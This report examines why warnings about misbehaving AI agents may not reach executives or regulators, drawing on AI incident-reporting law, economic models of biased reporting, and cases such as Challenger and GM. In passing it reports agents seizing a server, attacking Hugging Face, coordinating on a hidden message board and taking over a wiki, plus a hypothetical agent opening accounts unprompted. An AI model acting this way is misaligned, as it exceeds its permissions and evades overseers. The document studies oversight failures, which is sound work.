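- The state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors, and companies would have to disclose more about this work.

Testing during training would do the most to cover internal deployment, because it would not depend on a planned release or on anyone recognizing an incident. These are still proposals, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident remains in force. The effect of wider reporting will depend on how lawmakers word the new definition. If they removed the injury condition from loss of control, the definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the warnings that came before it.

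### Secrecy, capacity and too many reports

Companies have reasonable objections to telling governments more. Disclosing the share of computing power that a developer gives to internal models would reveal its research strategy, and news of a sudden increase might lead rivals to speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues accept this and suggest that companies publish only general summaries, delay sensitive details and give the rest to regulators or other trusted parties in confidence. This would protect most trade secrets. A company would still be embarrassed to tell a regulator that much of its AI's work goes unreviewed, but regulators need to know such facts.

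Securing the filings is harder, because a state office that held descriptions of every frontier developer's safeguards would be an attractive target for spies. Illinois lets companies require auditors to read sensitive material on site and leave without copies, and officials could review it the same way.

But strict secrecy keeps reports from people who could act on them or analyze them. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are of little use if they stay in a state agency with limited authority, especially when they concern national security, which states are poorly equipped to handle. They also point out that people outside government who had read the public accounts produced much of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face attack.

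Few state officials have the expertise to judge a frontier model. Bauer-Kahan's doubts about compliance suggest that California struggled even to check whether companies were following a fairly undemanding law. New York plans to fund its new office through fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, but agrees that the state must get better at evaluating models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

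More reporting could make the shortage of expertise worse. Agents misbehave often in testing, and requiring a report every time one exceeds its permissions could overwhelm a small office. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover all security breaches at AI companies. Arnold and Llerena would reserve fast reports for the most severe incidents. For many others, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face, they would accept a slower timetable, with a brief notice first if a full report would distract engineers from fixing the problem. That timetable may be too relaxed, given that OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding agents in control of a server. A short notice within 72 hours would take a company little effort and could still arrive in time for someone to ask a question.

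Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must send the state a summary of any risk assessment it carries out, it can avoid reporting problems by carrying out fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena therefore want the law to set a minimum standard for the assessments.

### One federal rule, and the voluntary framework

The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade associations opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Many critics of state laws would prefer one national rule. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still thought federal regulation was better, and called for a national institute to regulate reinforcement learning.

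A single federal rule would spare companies from tracking several deadlines during an emergency, and federal agencies have security expertise that states lack. But the burden of complying with three state laws is easy to exaggerate, because they share a definition of an incident and a company could meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. California and Illinois also allow their officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, though in Illinois that rule would have to include comparable audits.

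No such federal law exists. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws, a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). States that did not comply risked losing federal broadband money, Government Technology reported. Some supporters of a national law worry that Congress would copy California's. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set, enforce and update safety standards.

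The federal government has instead sought early access to models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

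Federal officials may therefore know more about upcoming products than any state does. But access tied to a release date might not cover a research model that a company never plans to sell, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the framework covers such models because, according to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

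## Why information is lost on its way up an organization

The five approaches rest on different ideas about why bad news doesn't reach the top. People who favour reporting through management tend to assume that managers are honest but busy. Those who want independent channels or disclosure to governments suspect that managers, or whole companies, have reasons to hide bad news. Specialists in incident reporting worry that staff may be afraid to report problems, or may see something important and think it normal. Economists and sociologists have theories about each of these causes, and a remedy for one may do little about another.

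Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent to plan its vans' routes. An engineer notices that the agent has opened an account for itself on a supplier's booking site, although nobody told it to. She sends a note to her team leader. Between him and the board are a head of department, the chief technology officer and the chief executive. The news has to be passed on five times to reach the directors, and it can be lost each time.

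### Small losses at every level

In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), the economist Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the American foreign service, called this problem "whispering down the lane", after the children's game in which a message changes as it passes along a line. According to an article on Econlib, an economics website, he expected errors to increase exponentially with the length of the chain and the complexity of the message.

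Oliver Williamson used the same idea in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He argued that instructions lose accuracy on their way down a hierarchy and information loses accuracy on its way up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote his argument at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015). If each hand-off preserves a share *a* of the content, two hand-offs preserve *a* × *a*, and *n* preserve *a*ⁿ. Williamson's exponent is *n* − 1 because his *n* counts levels, and six levels have five hand-offs between them.

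| Hand-offs | Content left if each preserves 90% | Content left if each preserves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 64% |
| 3 | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% |

If the engineer's note contains ten facts, about six will reach the directors when each manager passes on 90% of what he receives, and about three when each passes on 80%. A manager who leaves out one fact in five could reasonably believe that he is reporting well.

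Williamson stressed that information would be lost even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives. He cited Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which a drawing of an owl became a cat after eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch. A later Econlib post about experts in large organizations gives some everyday reasons for this. An expert has to leave things out of a summary to save the reader's time, and she loses precision when she puts technical terms into plain language. An executive who misunderstands the summary can't easily ask her what she meant, because several managers stand between them.

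An organization can lose less information by removing levels or by improving each hand-off. If each hand-off preserves 80% of the information, cutting the chain from five hand-offs to three raises the share that reaches the board from 33% to 51%. Keeping all five but improving each to 90% would raise it to 59%.

Removing levels also gives each remaining manager more people to supervise. With 100 engineers and ten subordinates per manager, a report needs two hand-offs to reach the top. With five subordinates per manager, it needs three. If managers with ten subordinates pass on 80% of what they hear and managers with five pass on 87%, the shorter chain delivers 64% of the content and the longer one 66%. A company that removes a layer of managers may gain nothing unless the remaining managers have time to read what they receive.

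To keep his model simple, Williamson assumed that every level loses the same share of information. But most of the detail may disappear when the first manager writes a summary, and a one-line message can then pass through many levels with little change. Suppose the team leader keeps half of the engineer's note and each of four later managers preserves 98% of what is left. The board receives 46% of the original. Removing one of the later hand-offs raises this only to 47%, but forwarding the original note past the team leader raises it to 92%. Attaching the engineer's own words to every summary would be easier than reorganizing the company.

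Managers at the same company have similar training and similar bosses, so they probably don't drop reports independently of one another. Suppose engineers' reports pass through five managers on their way to the board, and each manager would drop a fifth of all the reports. About 33% reach the board if the managers choose independently, and 80% if they would all drop the same fifth. But if that fifth contains all the bad news, the directors hear none of it. The average rate of loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a serious warning will get through.

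Managers can also correct errors in the reports they receive, which the formula ignores. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that monitoring could keep errors under control however large a firm became. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject their model because it implies that a copy can be more faithful than the original. This objection is good if information travels up only one chain. But a chief technology officer who hears about the agent from both the engineers and the finance team can compare the two accounts and ask about the differences.

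Anthony Downs argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) that organizations need this kind of duplication. He thought that spare channels and ways around middle managers look inefficient but let leaders check how distorted the official reports are. He developed the theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). The Nautilus Institute cites Downs for the point that a message condensed by many officials in turn ends up very different in quality.

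Downs also predicted that leaders of tall hierarchies would receive an overly optimistic picture that reflected their own preconceptions. Honest mistakes cannot easily explain this, since they should make the news look worse about as often as better. If reports consistently become rosier as they rise, somebody probably benefits from the change. In Downs's account, officials benefit because they are pursuing promotion, income or a quiet life at least part of the time.

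### Managers who benefit from softer news

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker and a listener who want slightly different things, as a manager and a leader might. The speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot check it. In the model, the speaker reveals only the range in which the truth lies. If both sides settle on the most informative pattern of communication available, the listener does better as their preferences become more similar.

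Suppose the head of department at the delivery company knows exactly how serious the agent's behaviour is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chief technology officer knows only that every value is equally likely, and she wants her response to match the severity. The head of department wants a response 0.05 weaker, because a strong one would delay his project. If she believed his numbers, he would report 0.55 when the truth was 0.60. She would realize this and add 0.05, which would give him a reason to understate the problem further. She therefore cannot take precise numbers from him at face value.

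But she can trust vaguer statements. Suppose he calls a problem "minor" if its severity is below about 0.53, "moderate" if it is between that and about 0.87, and "severe" if it is higher. Knowing only the range, she responds at its midpoint, which is 0.27 for "minor" and 0.70 for "moderate". When the true severity is 0.53, he has no preference between those two words, because he wants a response of 0.48, which is halfway between the two responses. He prefers "minor" if the problem is slightly less serious and "moderate" if it is slightly more serious, so he never gains by using the wrong word.

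The bias also limits how many different messages can carry information. Dean (2017) shows in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that each range must be wider than the one before it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.05, the difference is 0.2, and three ranges with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 fill a scale of length 1. A fourth range would not fit, because the four widths would have to be greater than 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. There can therefore be at most three distinct messages.

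With a bias of 0.25, a second range would have to be wider than the first by the length of the whole scale, which is impossible. At this bias or above, the officer therefore learns nothing from anything he says, even though the two still agree that worse problems deserve stronger responses. Reducing the bias to 0.01 would allow seven messages.

Even three messages reduce the officer's typical error from 0.29, with no information, to 0.13. But she learns much more from bad news than from good, because "severe" covers about an eighth of the scale and "minor" covers more than half. Directors should therefore be cautious about reassurance from a manager who dislikes raising alarms, and take his rare alarms seriously.

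The head of department would also benefit, on average, from being more honest. Before learning how serious a problem was, both he and the officer would prefer a binding promise that he would report the exact number. Once he knows the number, he is tempted to shade it, which is a good argument for setting reporting rules in advance. Boeing's 24-hour rule works partly this way. Giving the officer access to the agent's logs would also help, because in the model she cannot check his claims.

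Unlike the manager in the model, real managers may not know how serious a problem is, and they talk to the same executives every week, so they can lose their reputation for honesty. Communication can also fail when interests are aligned. Dean notes that there is always a stable outcome in which the speaker says nothing meaningful and the listener ignores him. Staff have little reason to write careful reports if executives have stopped reading them, and executives have little reason to read careless ones.

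An employee can also distort a report without caring what decision follows from it. In Canice Prendergast's model, from *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), a manager wants a worker to investigate something but has no objective measure of how well he has done it. She compares his report with her own impression and rewards him if they agree. The worker has some idea of what she thinks, so he moves his report towards her opinion. She therefore learns less of what he found, because the report partly repeats what she already believed.

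At the delivery company, the team leader might know that the chief technology officer considers the agent harmless. If she decides his bonus, he has a reason to write "the agent may have reused an existing account" even though the engineer told him otherwise. She can reduce this pressure by asking for his findings before giving her own view. She could also make his pay depend less on her judgement of his reports. In Prendergast's model, however, rewards linked to the report encourage the worker to investigate thoroughly as well as to conform, so a firm that removes them may get honest reports based on less thorough investigation.

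Both models concern one speaker and one listener. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that a whole workforce can come to believe that raising problems is pointless or dangerous. They traced this belief to managers who fear negative feedback and who assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to centralize decisions and give staff few ways to comment on them. New employees then learn from their colleagues what not to mention, even if nobody has punished them for speaking up.

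This makes self-interest harder to fix. A company can protect the engineer from dismissal, but she may still say nothing if she thinks nobody will act. Like the hospital nurses, she would also need to see earlier reports lead to changes. Morrison and Milliken offered a theory and did not measure how many firms have this problem. A quiet workforce could also mean that little is going wrong.

If self-interest is the main cause, removing a level helps only if the people who remain have less to gain from softening the news. Companies would do better to protect people who report problems, stop rewarding managers for a clean record, and check reports against other evidence. According to the Econlib article on Tullock, he thought unannounced reviews of subordinates' work could discourage office politics without costing too much. Executives may resist similar scrutiny of themselves. Downs expected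 top officials to fear thorough investigations by outsiders, because these officials know how much of their organization's activity has little to do with its official goals.

### Warnings that fit no category

Sometimes people see a warning clearly, have no reason to hide it and still do nothing. The British sociologist Barry Turner examined how this happens in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), drawing on 84 official accident reports. He argued that a disaster typically has an incubation period, often lasting years, in which events accumulate that contradict what people believe about the dangers they face. People overlook these events or explain them away because their training and procedures have taught them to look for other dangers.

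One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966, killing 144 people. The coal industry took great care to prevent accidents underground but had no comparable system for the waste above ground. Local people had complained about the heap, but mainly about slurry and flooding. Turner called problems like these decoys, meaning well-defined dangers that draw attention away from a worse one. People who deal with a decoy may believe they have dealt with the whole danger.

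In July 2026, OpenAI's compromised server may have drawn attention away from the agents' message board. The server was a familiar kind of problem, and leaders who did not know about the message board could easily have thought the incident was over once the server was repaired.

Turner also observed that the relevant facts are often spread among groups that never compare them. At the delivery company, the engineer knows the agent has opened an account, the finance team has an unexplained invoice from the supplier, and the security team has noticed logins at night. Each group might honestly file its observation as a minor fault. Even if all three reports reached the directors accurately, they would see three minor faults unless somebody realized that all three concerned the same agent.

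Turner's evidence is limited because he started with disasters. Investigators who know the outcome can find earlier events that seem to point to it, and companies that never had an accident may have ignored just as many strange events. His work is a good guide to how people miss warnings, but not to how often a strange event is worth pursuing.

In a 1982 article, the sociologist Ron Westrum discussed child abuse, which doctors were slow to recognize as a cause of injuries. The radiologist John Caffey had described children with unexplained broken bones and bleeding around the brain in 1946, but "battered-child syndrome" became a diagnosis only in 1962. Westrum thought paediatricians had assumed they would already know if parents were injuring their children. He called this assumption the fallacy of centrality. A chief executive who receives reports from every department could easily make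 the same mistake.

Westrum later described three types of organizational culture in *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004). Leaders care most about their own power in a pathological culture, about rules and departmental territory in a bureaucratic one, and about the organization's purpose in a generative one.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who bring bad news | Leaders punish them | Leaders neglect them | Leaders train them to bring it |
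| Responsibility | People avoid it | Each department keeps to its own part | People share it |
| Links between teams | Leaders discourage them | Leaders tolerate them | Leaders encourage them |
| Response to failure | Finding a scapegoat | Deciding who broke the rules | Finding out what caused it |

Westrum's three cultures differ mainly in whether bad news harms the person who brings it and whether it can pass from one team to another. Whistleblower protection matters most in a pathological culture. In a bureaucratic culture, the engineer is safe, but her note may sit in a queue because opening accounts on suppliers' sites is not clearly any department's job. A generative culture deals with both problems.

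He also listed six possible responses to an unwelcome discovery. An organization can suppress the messenger, isolate her, play down the message with public relations, fix only the case at hand (a local fix), fix the same fault wherever it occurs (a global fix), or hold an inquiry into the underlying cause. OpenAI made a local fix when it rebuilt its server. The next day it reported the flaw to the software's developer, which was a step towards a global fix because other users could then protect themselves. Neither action was an inquiry into the agents' behaviour.

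Westrum's categories describe a response better than they explain it. If an observer calls a company generative because news travels well there, the label cannot then explain why it does. A large company can also contain all three cultures, with a security team that welcomes odd reports and a product team that hates them.

If people don't recognize warnings, a company should give its teams shared definitions and have someone compare reports across teams. One useful definition is the American government's "control incident", which covers some of the actions that agents take without instructions. An engineer who has read it is more likely to question an account that an agent opened for itself. But definitions can't cover behaviour that nobody has imagined, so companies also need reviewers like NASA's analysts, who read reports that staff send in when in doubt.

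### How to tell the causes apart

The explanations lead to different predictions about which reforms will work.

| Main cause | What should help | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Small losses at every level | Fewer hand-offs; sending the original note with each summary | Legal protection for whistleblowers |
| Self-interest | Protection for staff, aligned incentives, and checks against logs | Removing a level, if the remaining managers have the same interests |
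| Failure to recognize a warning | Shared definitions, and reviewers who compare reports across teams | An anonymous hotline, because staff do not think they have anything to report |

Some of these remedies work against each other. If the delivery company removes its heads of department to shorten the chain, it may lose the only people who hear from both engineers and security staff. If it punishes managers for failing to pass on serious warnings, they may become more honest about problems they recognize but avoid asking questions that could reveal new ones. Reporting to a government adds another hand-off, and the company writing the report has its own interests, but a regulator that receives reports from several companies can compare them.

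A record of one warning's path could help identify the cause. Investigators would need to see what each person received, what they passed on, when and to whom, and what they thought about it at the time. Private messages can show whether someone understood more than they reported. The table gives three hypothetical versions of the engineer's case.

| Evidence | Small losses | Self-interest | Failure to recognize |
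|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader's report | "Agent opened an account on a supplier's site; also two routing faults" | The same | The same |
| Head of department's report | "Some account and routing faults" | "Agent performing well" | None; he closed the case as routine |
| His private message that day | "Forty of these to summarize by noon" | "This can't come out before the budget meeting" | "Agents log in to things all day" |

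The phrase "some account and routing faults" could be either a hurried summary or a deliberate evasion, so the reports alone would not show whether the manager recognized the warning. The private messages could also mislead, because people easily regard a problem as routine when taking it seriously would be inconvenient. A manager may sincerely fail to recognize a warning because of his own interests. Investigators could give the original note to several specialists who have no stake in the project and do not know what happened later. If most of them also call the problem routine, failure to recognize the warning is the more likely explanation.

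Investigators could also follow good news of similar length and complexity along the same route. If the good news arrives intact and the warning does not, overload is probably not the main cause. A single result could be a coincidence, so they should repeat the comparison with other reports before they reorganize a company. Experiments and accident inquiries provide some broader evidence on how much information people filter out.

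Too little is public so far to apply such a test to the message board that an OpenAI team saw in May 2026. If the team sent a report, internal emails and tickets could show how its wording changed and where it stopped. If nobody wrote one, investigators would have to ask team members whether they were afraid to report the message board, expected nobody to act, or did not think it was important.

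## How much information is lost: experiments, surveys and accident inquiries

Researchers have studied the reluctance to pass on bad news since at least the 1960s. Some ran experiments and others asked employees what they kept quiet about, while official investigators traced particular warnings after disasters. They have found plenty of filtering. But measuring what share of its warnings a company loses requires a complete list of them, and hardly anyone has had one.

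### Experiments on passing on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment with 36 people who thought they were there to compare deodorants. While each participant worked, someone came in with a message that a man called Glenn Lester should call home at once for either very good or very bad news. The experimenters then left the room, and an actor playing Lester walked in.

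All but one of the participants told the recipient that he had a message. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 82% of those who had heard good news told him it was good. Only 26% of those who had heard bad news told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else. These percentages fit 14 people out of 17 and five out of 19. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 percentage points.

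In a 1972 follow-up, all participants told the person concerned about good news, but only half told him about bad news. When a bystander came in instead, 85% told him the news. Participants remembered the message but were reluctant to tell the person it would upset. This is a problem for companies because the manager who should hear a warning is often the one whose project it threatens, so an engineer may complain to a colleague about a problem but never mention it to her boss.

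People are reluctant to pass on bad news partly because they worry about how they will look. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give people their test results. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* reports that participants delivered bad results more slowly than good ones if they believed the other person could see them, but equally quickly if they did not. A written report might therefore lose less information than a conversation. But people also filter news for strangers they will never meet. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), experimenters left postcards on public transport in five European cities. In every city except Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important.

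None of these people had a duty to pass anything on, but Head and colleagues told about 35 students playing middle managers to relay budget decisions to the supervisors below them. The researchers expected the students to deliver bad news by memo or telephone, but they chose to deliver it in person more often than by either method. This suggests that explicit instructions can change how people handle bad news, which supports rules like Boeing's 24-hour notice to directors. However, the students were passing news down to people who could not end their careers.

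Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts published three laboratory experiments in 1974 on how rank and trust affect what people report to each other. Participants favoured good news when they wrote to a superior, and held more back from someone they distrusted. A superior in a laboratory cannot promote or dismiss anyone, so the experiments may understate these effects at work.

### Bad news about software projects

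Software projects give researchers many chances to study how people report bad news, because the projects often run late and their managers have to report progress regularly. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, described a troubled project to participants and asked whether they would report it. The researchers varied how much damage failure would cause and how much wrongdoing was involved. Participants who thought someone ought to report the problem felt more responsible for reporting it themselves.

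Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly and confirmed this, though only for reporting inside the organization. In the original experiment, people who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, but in the replication they were more reluctant. The two studies therefore give executives little reason to expect that a speech about personal responsibility will bring in more warnings.

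In another experiment of this kind, described in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'*, Keil, Smith and colleagues found that the organization's climate and whether the boss had any other way of discovering the problem both affected people's willingness to report it. A weakness of all these experiments is that participants say what they would do in an imaginary company, and they risk nothing by saying they would report the problem.

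One estimate, also from software, is that managers bias 60% of status reports on high-risk projects, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. If so, 40% of reports are too optimistic and 20% are too pessimistic. An executive could not correct for this by marking every report down, because that would make the pessimistic ones less accurate.

But the figure came from a simulation model, not a count of misleading reports. Keil, Smith and colleagues explain in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014) that the model relied on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, and that nobody knows exactly how often misreporting happens. The researchers' magazine article, which appears in Shyam's Slide Share Presentations' *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), describes them as having reviewed the managers' records, which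 makes the estimate sound firmer than it is.

Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people connected with nine computer projects in one American state. An independent board audited the projects and could cut off their funding. Some teams thought the auditors were unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and demanded more information, which made these teams even more defensive.

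These findings are a warning for AI companies that plan to rely on internal audit. They do not show that audits do more harm than good, because the study had no unaudited projects for comparison. The oversight board also sponsored the research, although the findings are unflattering to it.

### What employees keep to themselves

In a study published in 1962, William Read asked 52 managers at three companies about their problems at work, and asked their bosses what those problems were. The two accounts matched less well when the subordinate was eager for promotion, especially if he did not trust his boss. This is useful evidence because Read compared the accounts instead of asking people whether they hid things. But a mismatch could also mean that the boss had forgotten or had not listened.

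Later surveys had similar results. Smith and two other colleagues found in 2013 that people with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport the status of a software project. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility in 1986. According to The Decision Lab, employees distorted information less when they trusted their supervisors and more when they were unsure of their own role. OpenAI's promise to clarify who can stop a test run might reduce this kind of uncertainty.

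Still, these are correlations in self-reported data. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviewed the older research and concluded that ambition and distrust probably increase filtering, but that the evidence was inconsistent.

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for business degrees. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. The 34 include anyone who held back even once, however often they spoke up otherwise, so the result doesn't show that 85% of employees routinely stay silent. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, which is a better guide to everyday behaviour.

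The interviews are more informative about reasons. The counts below follow from the published percentages, and many people gave more than one reason.

| Reason for staying silent | People out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of losing a job, promotion or other punishment | 9 |
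| Worry about hurting or embarrassing someone else | 8 |

Whistleblower protection laws mainly address the fear of punishment, so a company that fully complied with California's law could still have many employees who don't report problems.

Fifteen of the 40 said they had avoided raising the performance of a colleague or boss, and 14 said they had avoided raising problems with how the organization worked. A report about a misbehaving AI agent may involve both subjects, since someone chose the agent's permissions and someone was supposed to be watching it.

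Of the 34 people who had stayed silent, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. If they were right, a problem can be widely known among staff without reaching management, so a board should not assume that someone will speak up just because many people know. But the sample was small, the volunteers knew what the study was about, and nobody checked whether their concerns were justified.

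James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the beliefs behind such silence in interviews and surveys published in 2011. They found that many employees thought they needed solid data or a solution before raising a problem, should never go over the boss's head, and should not embarrass the boss in front of others. These beliefs helped predict silence even after the researchers accounted for differences between bosses. But the same people reported both their beliefs and their silence, so some may have adopted the beliefs to excuse the silence.

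The belief that people need solid data before they report a problem could be especially harmful at an AI company, because the first engineer to notice agents leaving each other notes would have seen something odd but wouldn't be able to explain it.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan pooled earlier studies of employees who speak up and employees who hold back. The two behaviours were only weakly related. Speaking up depended more on whether people thought they could make a difference, while holding back depended more on whether they felt safe. Directors who receive many suggestions from staff should therefore not assume that the same people are also telling them about problems.

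### A direct measure from one company

Most of this research relies on what people say about themselves. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) uses records of real decisions. A European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees invited staff to submit ideas through a website. Middle managers read each idea and decided whether to pass it to their superiors. They judged about half of the ideas relevant and passed on roughly two-thirds of those, or about a third of all the ideas. Nobody rechecked the ideas that the managers considered irrelevant.

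Many of the ideas may have been poor, so the managers did not necessarily lose two-thirds of the useful information. The study tested whether hierarchy changed the managers' choices. Economists had predicted that managers with more superiors would pass on more ideas, trusting someone higher up to catch their mistakes. But across 9,765 ideas, managers in divisions with steeper hierarchies passed on fewer.

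The finding is less secure than the number of ideas makes it look. The company had only three main divisions, so any other difference between them could explain the result. Reitzig and Maciejovsky ruled out several alternative explanations, but three divisions are too few to rule out the rest. The study also tracked suggestions for improvement, which are easier to pass on than bad news.

Sixty students then played middle managers in a laboratory experiment. They passed on far fewer ideas when they felt they had little control over the outcome, while fear of criticism for a mistake made little difference. NYU Stern describes three further studies in which feeling powerless was a key reason people stayed silent.

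Fear was prominent, however, in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues. The results are compatible, because students risking a few euros have less to fear than employees risking their reputations. Reitzig and Maciejovsky also modelled lack of control as an administrative burden for every idea passed on, so their result may partly reflect paperwork, which companies can reduce more easily than fear.

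### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had worried about the seals for some time, and one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in a memo in July 1985. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended in a teleconference that NASA not launch below 53°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument.

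The warning therefore passed from the engineers to their own managers and on to NASA, but did not reach the people who could cancel the launch. Pressure from an important customer explains this better than small losses at every level, because Thiokol's managers had heard their engineers' case in full. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that engineers and managers had also come to accept damaged seals as normal after years of successful flights with them.

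The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked for the chance that a shuttle engine would fail during a flight. Engineers put it between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, and a manager put it at 1 in 100,000, which is more than 300 times lower. In Feynman's account, the manager was Judson Lovingood of the Marshall center, who was sitting in the same room as the engineers. The Decision Lab contradicts this account by attributing the lower figure to the head of NASA, and it suggests that the estimate had probably become more optimistic at each level below him.

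The gap therefore does not show how an estimate changes as it is passed up a long reporting chain. Lovingood had first answered that NASA could not quantify the risk and relied partly on engineering judgement. He may have sincerely believed his figure, and the engineers may never have given him theirs. The question was also about the shuttle's main engines, which did not cause the accident.

### General Motors' ignition switch

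General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. In a 2014 report to GM's board, Anton Valukas, a lawyer hired by the company, traced the warnings about the switch.

| Date | What someone at GM knew | What happened next |
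|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The switch turned more easily than the specification allowed | An engineer approved it anyway |
| November 2004 | Cobalts could stall if a driver knocked the key | Engineers opened an inquiry and closed it four months later without a fix |
| December 2005 | More drivers had complained of stalling | GM told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings |
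| April 2006 | A stronger switch was available | The same engineer approved it but kept the old part number, which misled later investigators |
| 2007 | A Wisconsin police report linked the switch to airbags that failed in a fatal crash | The report stayed in GM's files |
| April 2013 | A lawsuit revealed that the switch had changed | GM took nine more months to decide on a recall |

The decision to recall the cars came more than nine years after the first inquiry. During that time, engineers, lawyers and committees passed the warning among themselves. Valukas found no evidence that the chief executive or the directors knew about the defect until shortly before the recall.

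Valukas attributed much of the delay to engineers' classification of stalling as a customer convenience issue. They chose that category because a driver could still steer and brake. They did not realize that the same fault disabled the airbags, so nobody treated it as urgent. In 2026, OpenAI similarly classified its agents' takeover of a German wiki as misalignment rather than as a security incident.

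Fear of legal trouble also played a part at GM. A 2008 staff presentation advised employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports, which would have made it harder for senior readers to spot a dangerous fault. Valukas's account is detailed and often harsh, but his law firm had worked for GM before, and critics questioned whether he would have blamed GM's most senior executives.

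### What disasters leave out

Inquiries are good at showing where a warning stopped, but like Turner's research they start from disasters, which makes filtering look more common than it is. Suppose a manufacturer's staff notice 100 dangerous faults over a decade and warn someone about each one. Ninety warnings reach the right person, and those faults are fixed. The other ten warnings are lost, and each of those faults causes an accident. Investigators who study the ten accidents will find a lost warning every time, although the company lost only one warning in ten.

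The staff may also have raised 900 concerns about problems that never happened. An investigator who knows which part failed can easily pick out the memo about that part, but an executive who received all 1,000 memos could not. The evidence from Blue Bell, Boeing and OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is limited in the same way, because outsiders examined those companies' warnings only after something had gone wrong.

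The federal inspectors who studied hospitals avoided this problem by sampling patients, so they could estimate the rate of missed harm much better than an accident inquiry can. But their estimate only covers how much harm hospitals recorded, and doesn't show how much of that record reached the people in charge.

### What executives know about their staff's use of AI

Executives surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey estimated that 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, but 13% of employees said they did, according to McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees’ AI use*. Practical Ecommerce's *Charts* (2025) reports that the survey covered 3,613 employees and 238 senior executives, mostly in the United States, in October and November 2024.

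Sampling error among the employees is far too small to explain the threefold gap, but the gap does not prove that anyone withheld information. Many companies may not have asked their employees. Executives may have based their guesses on officially purchased tools or outdated figures. Employees may also have overestimated their own use, since few people can say accurately what fills 30% of their day. Unless the executives and employees worked at the same companies, some executives may have been right about their own staff.

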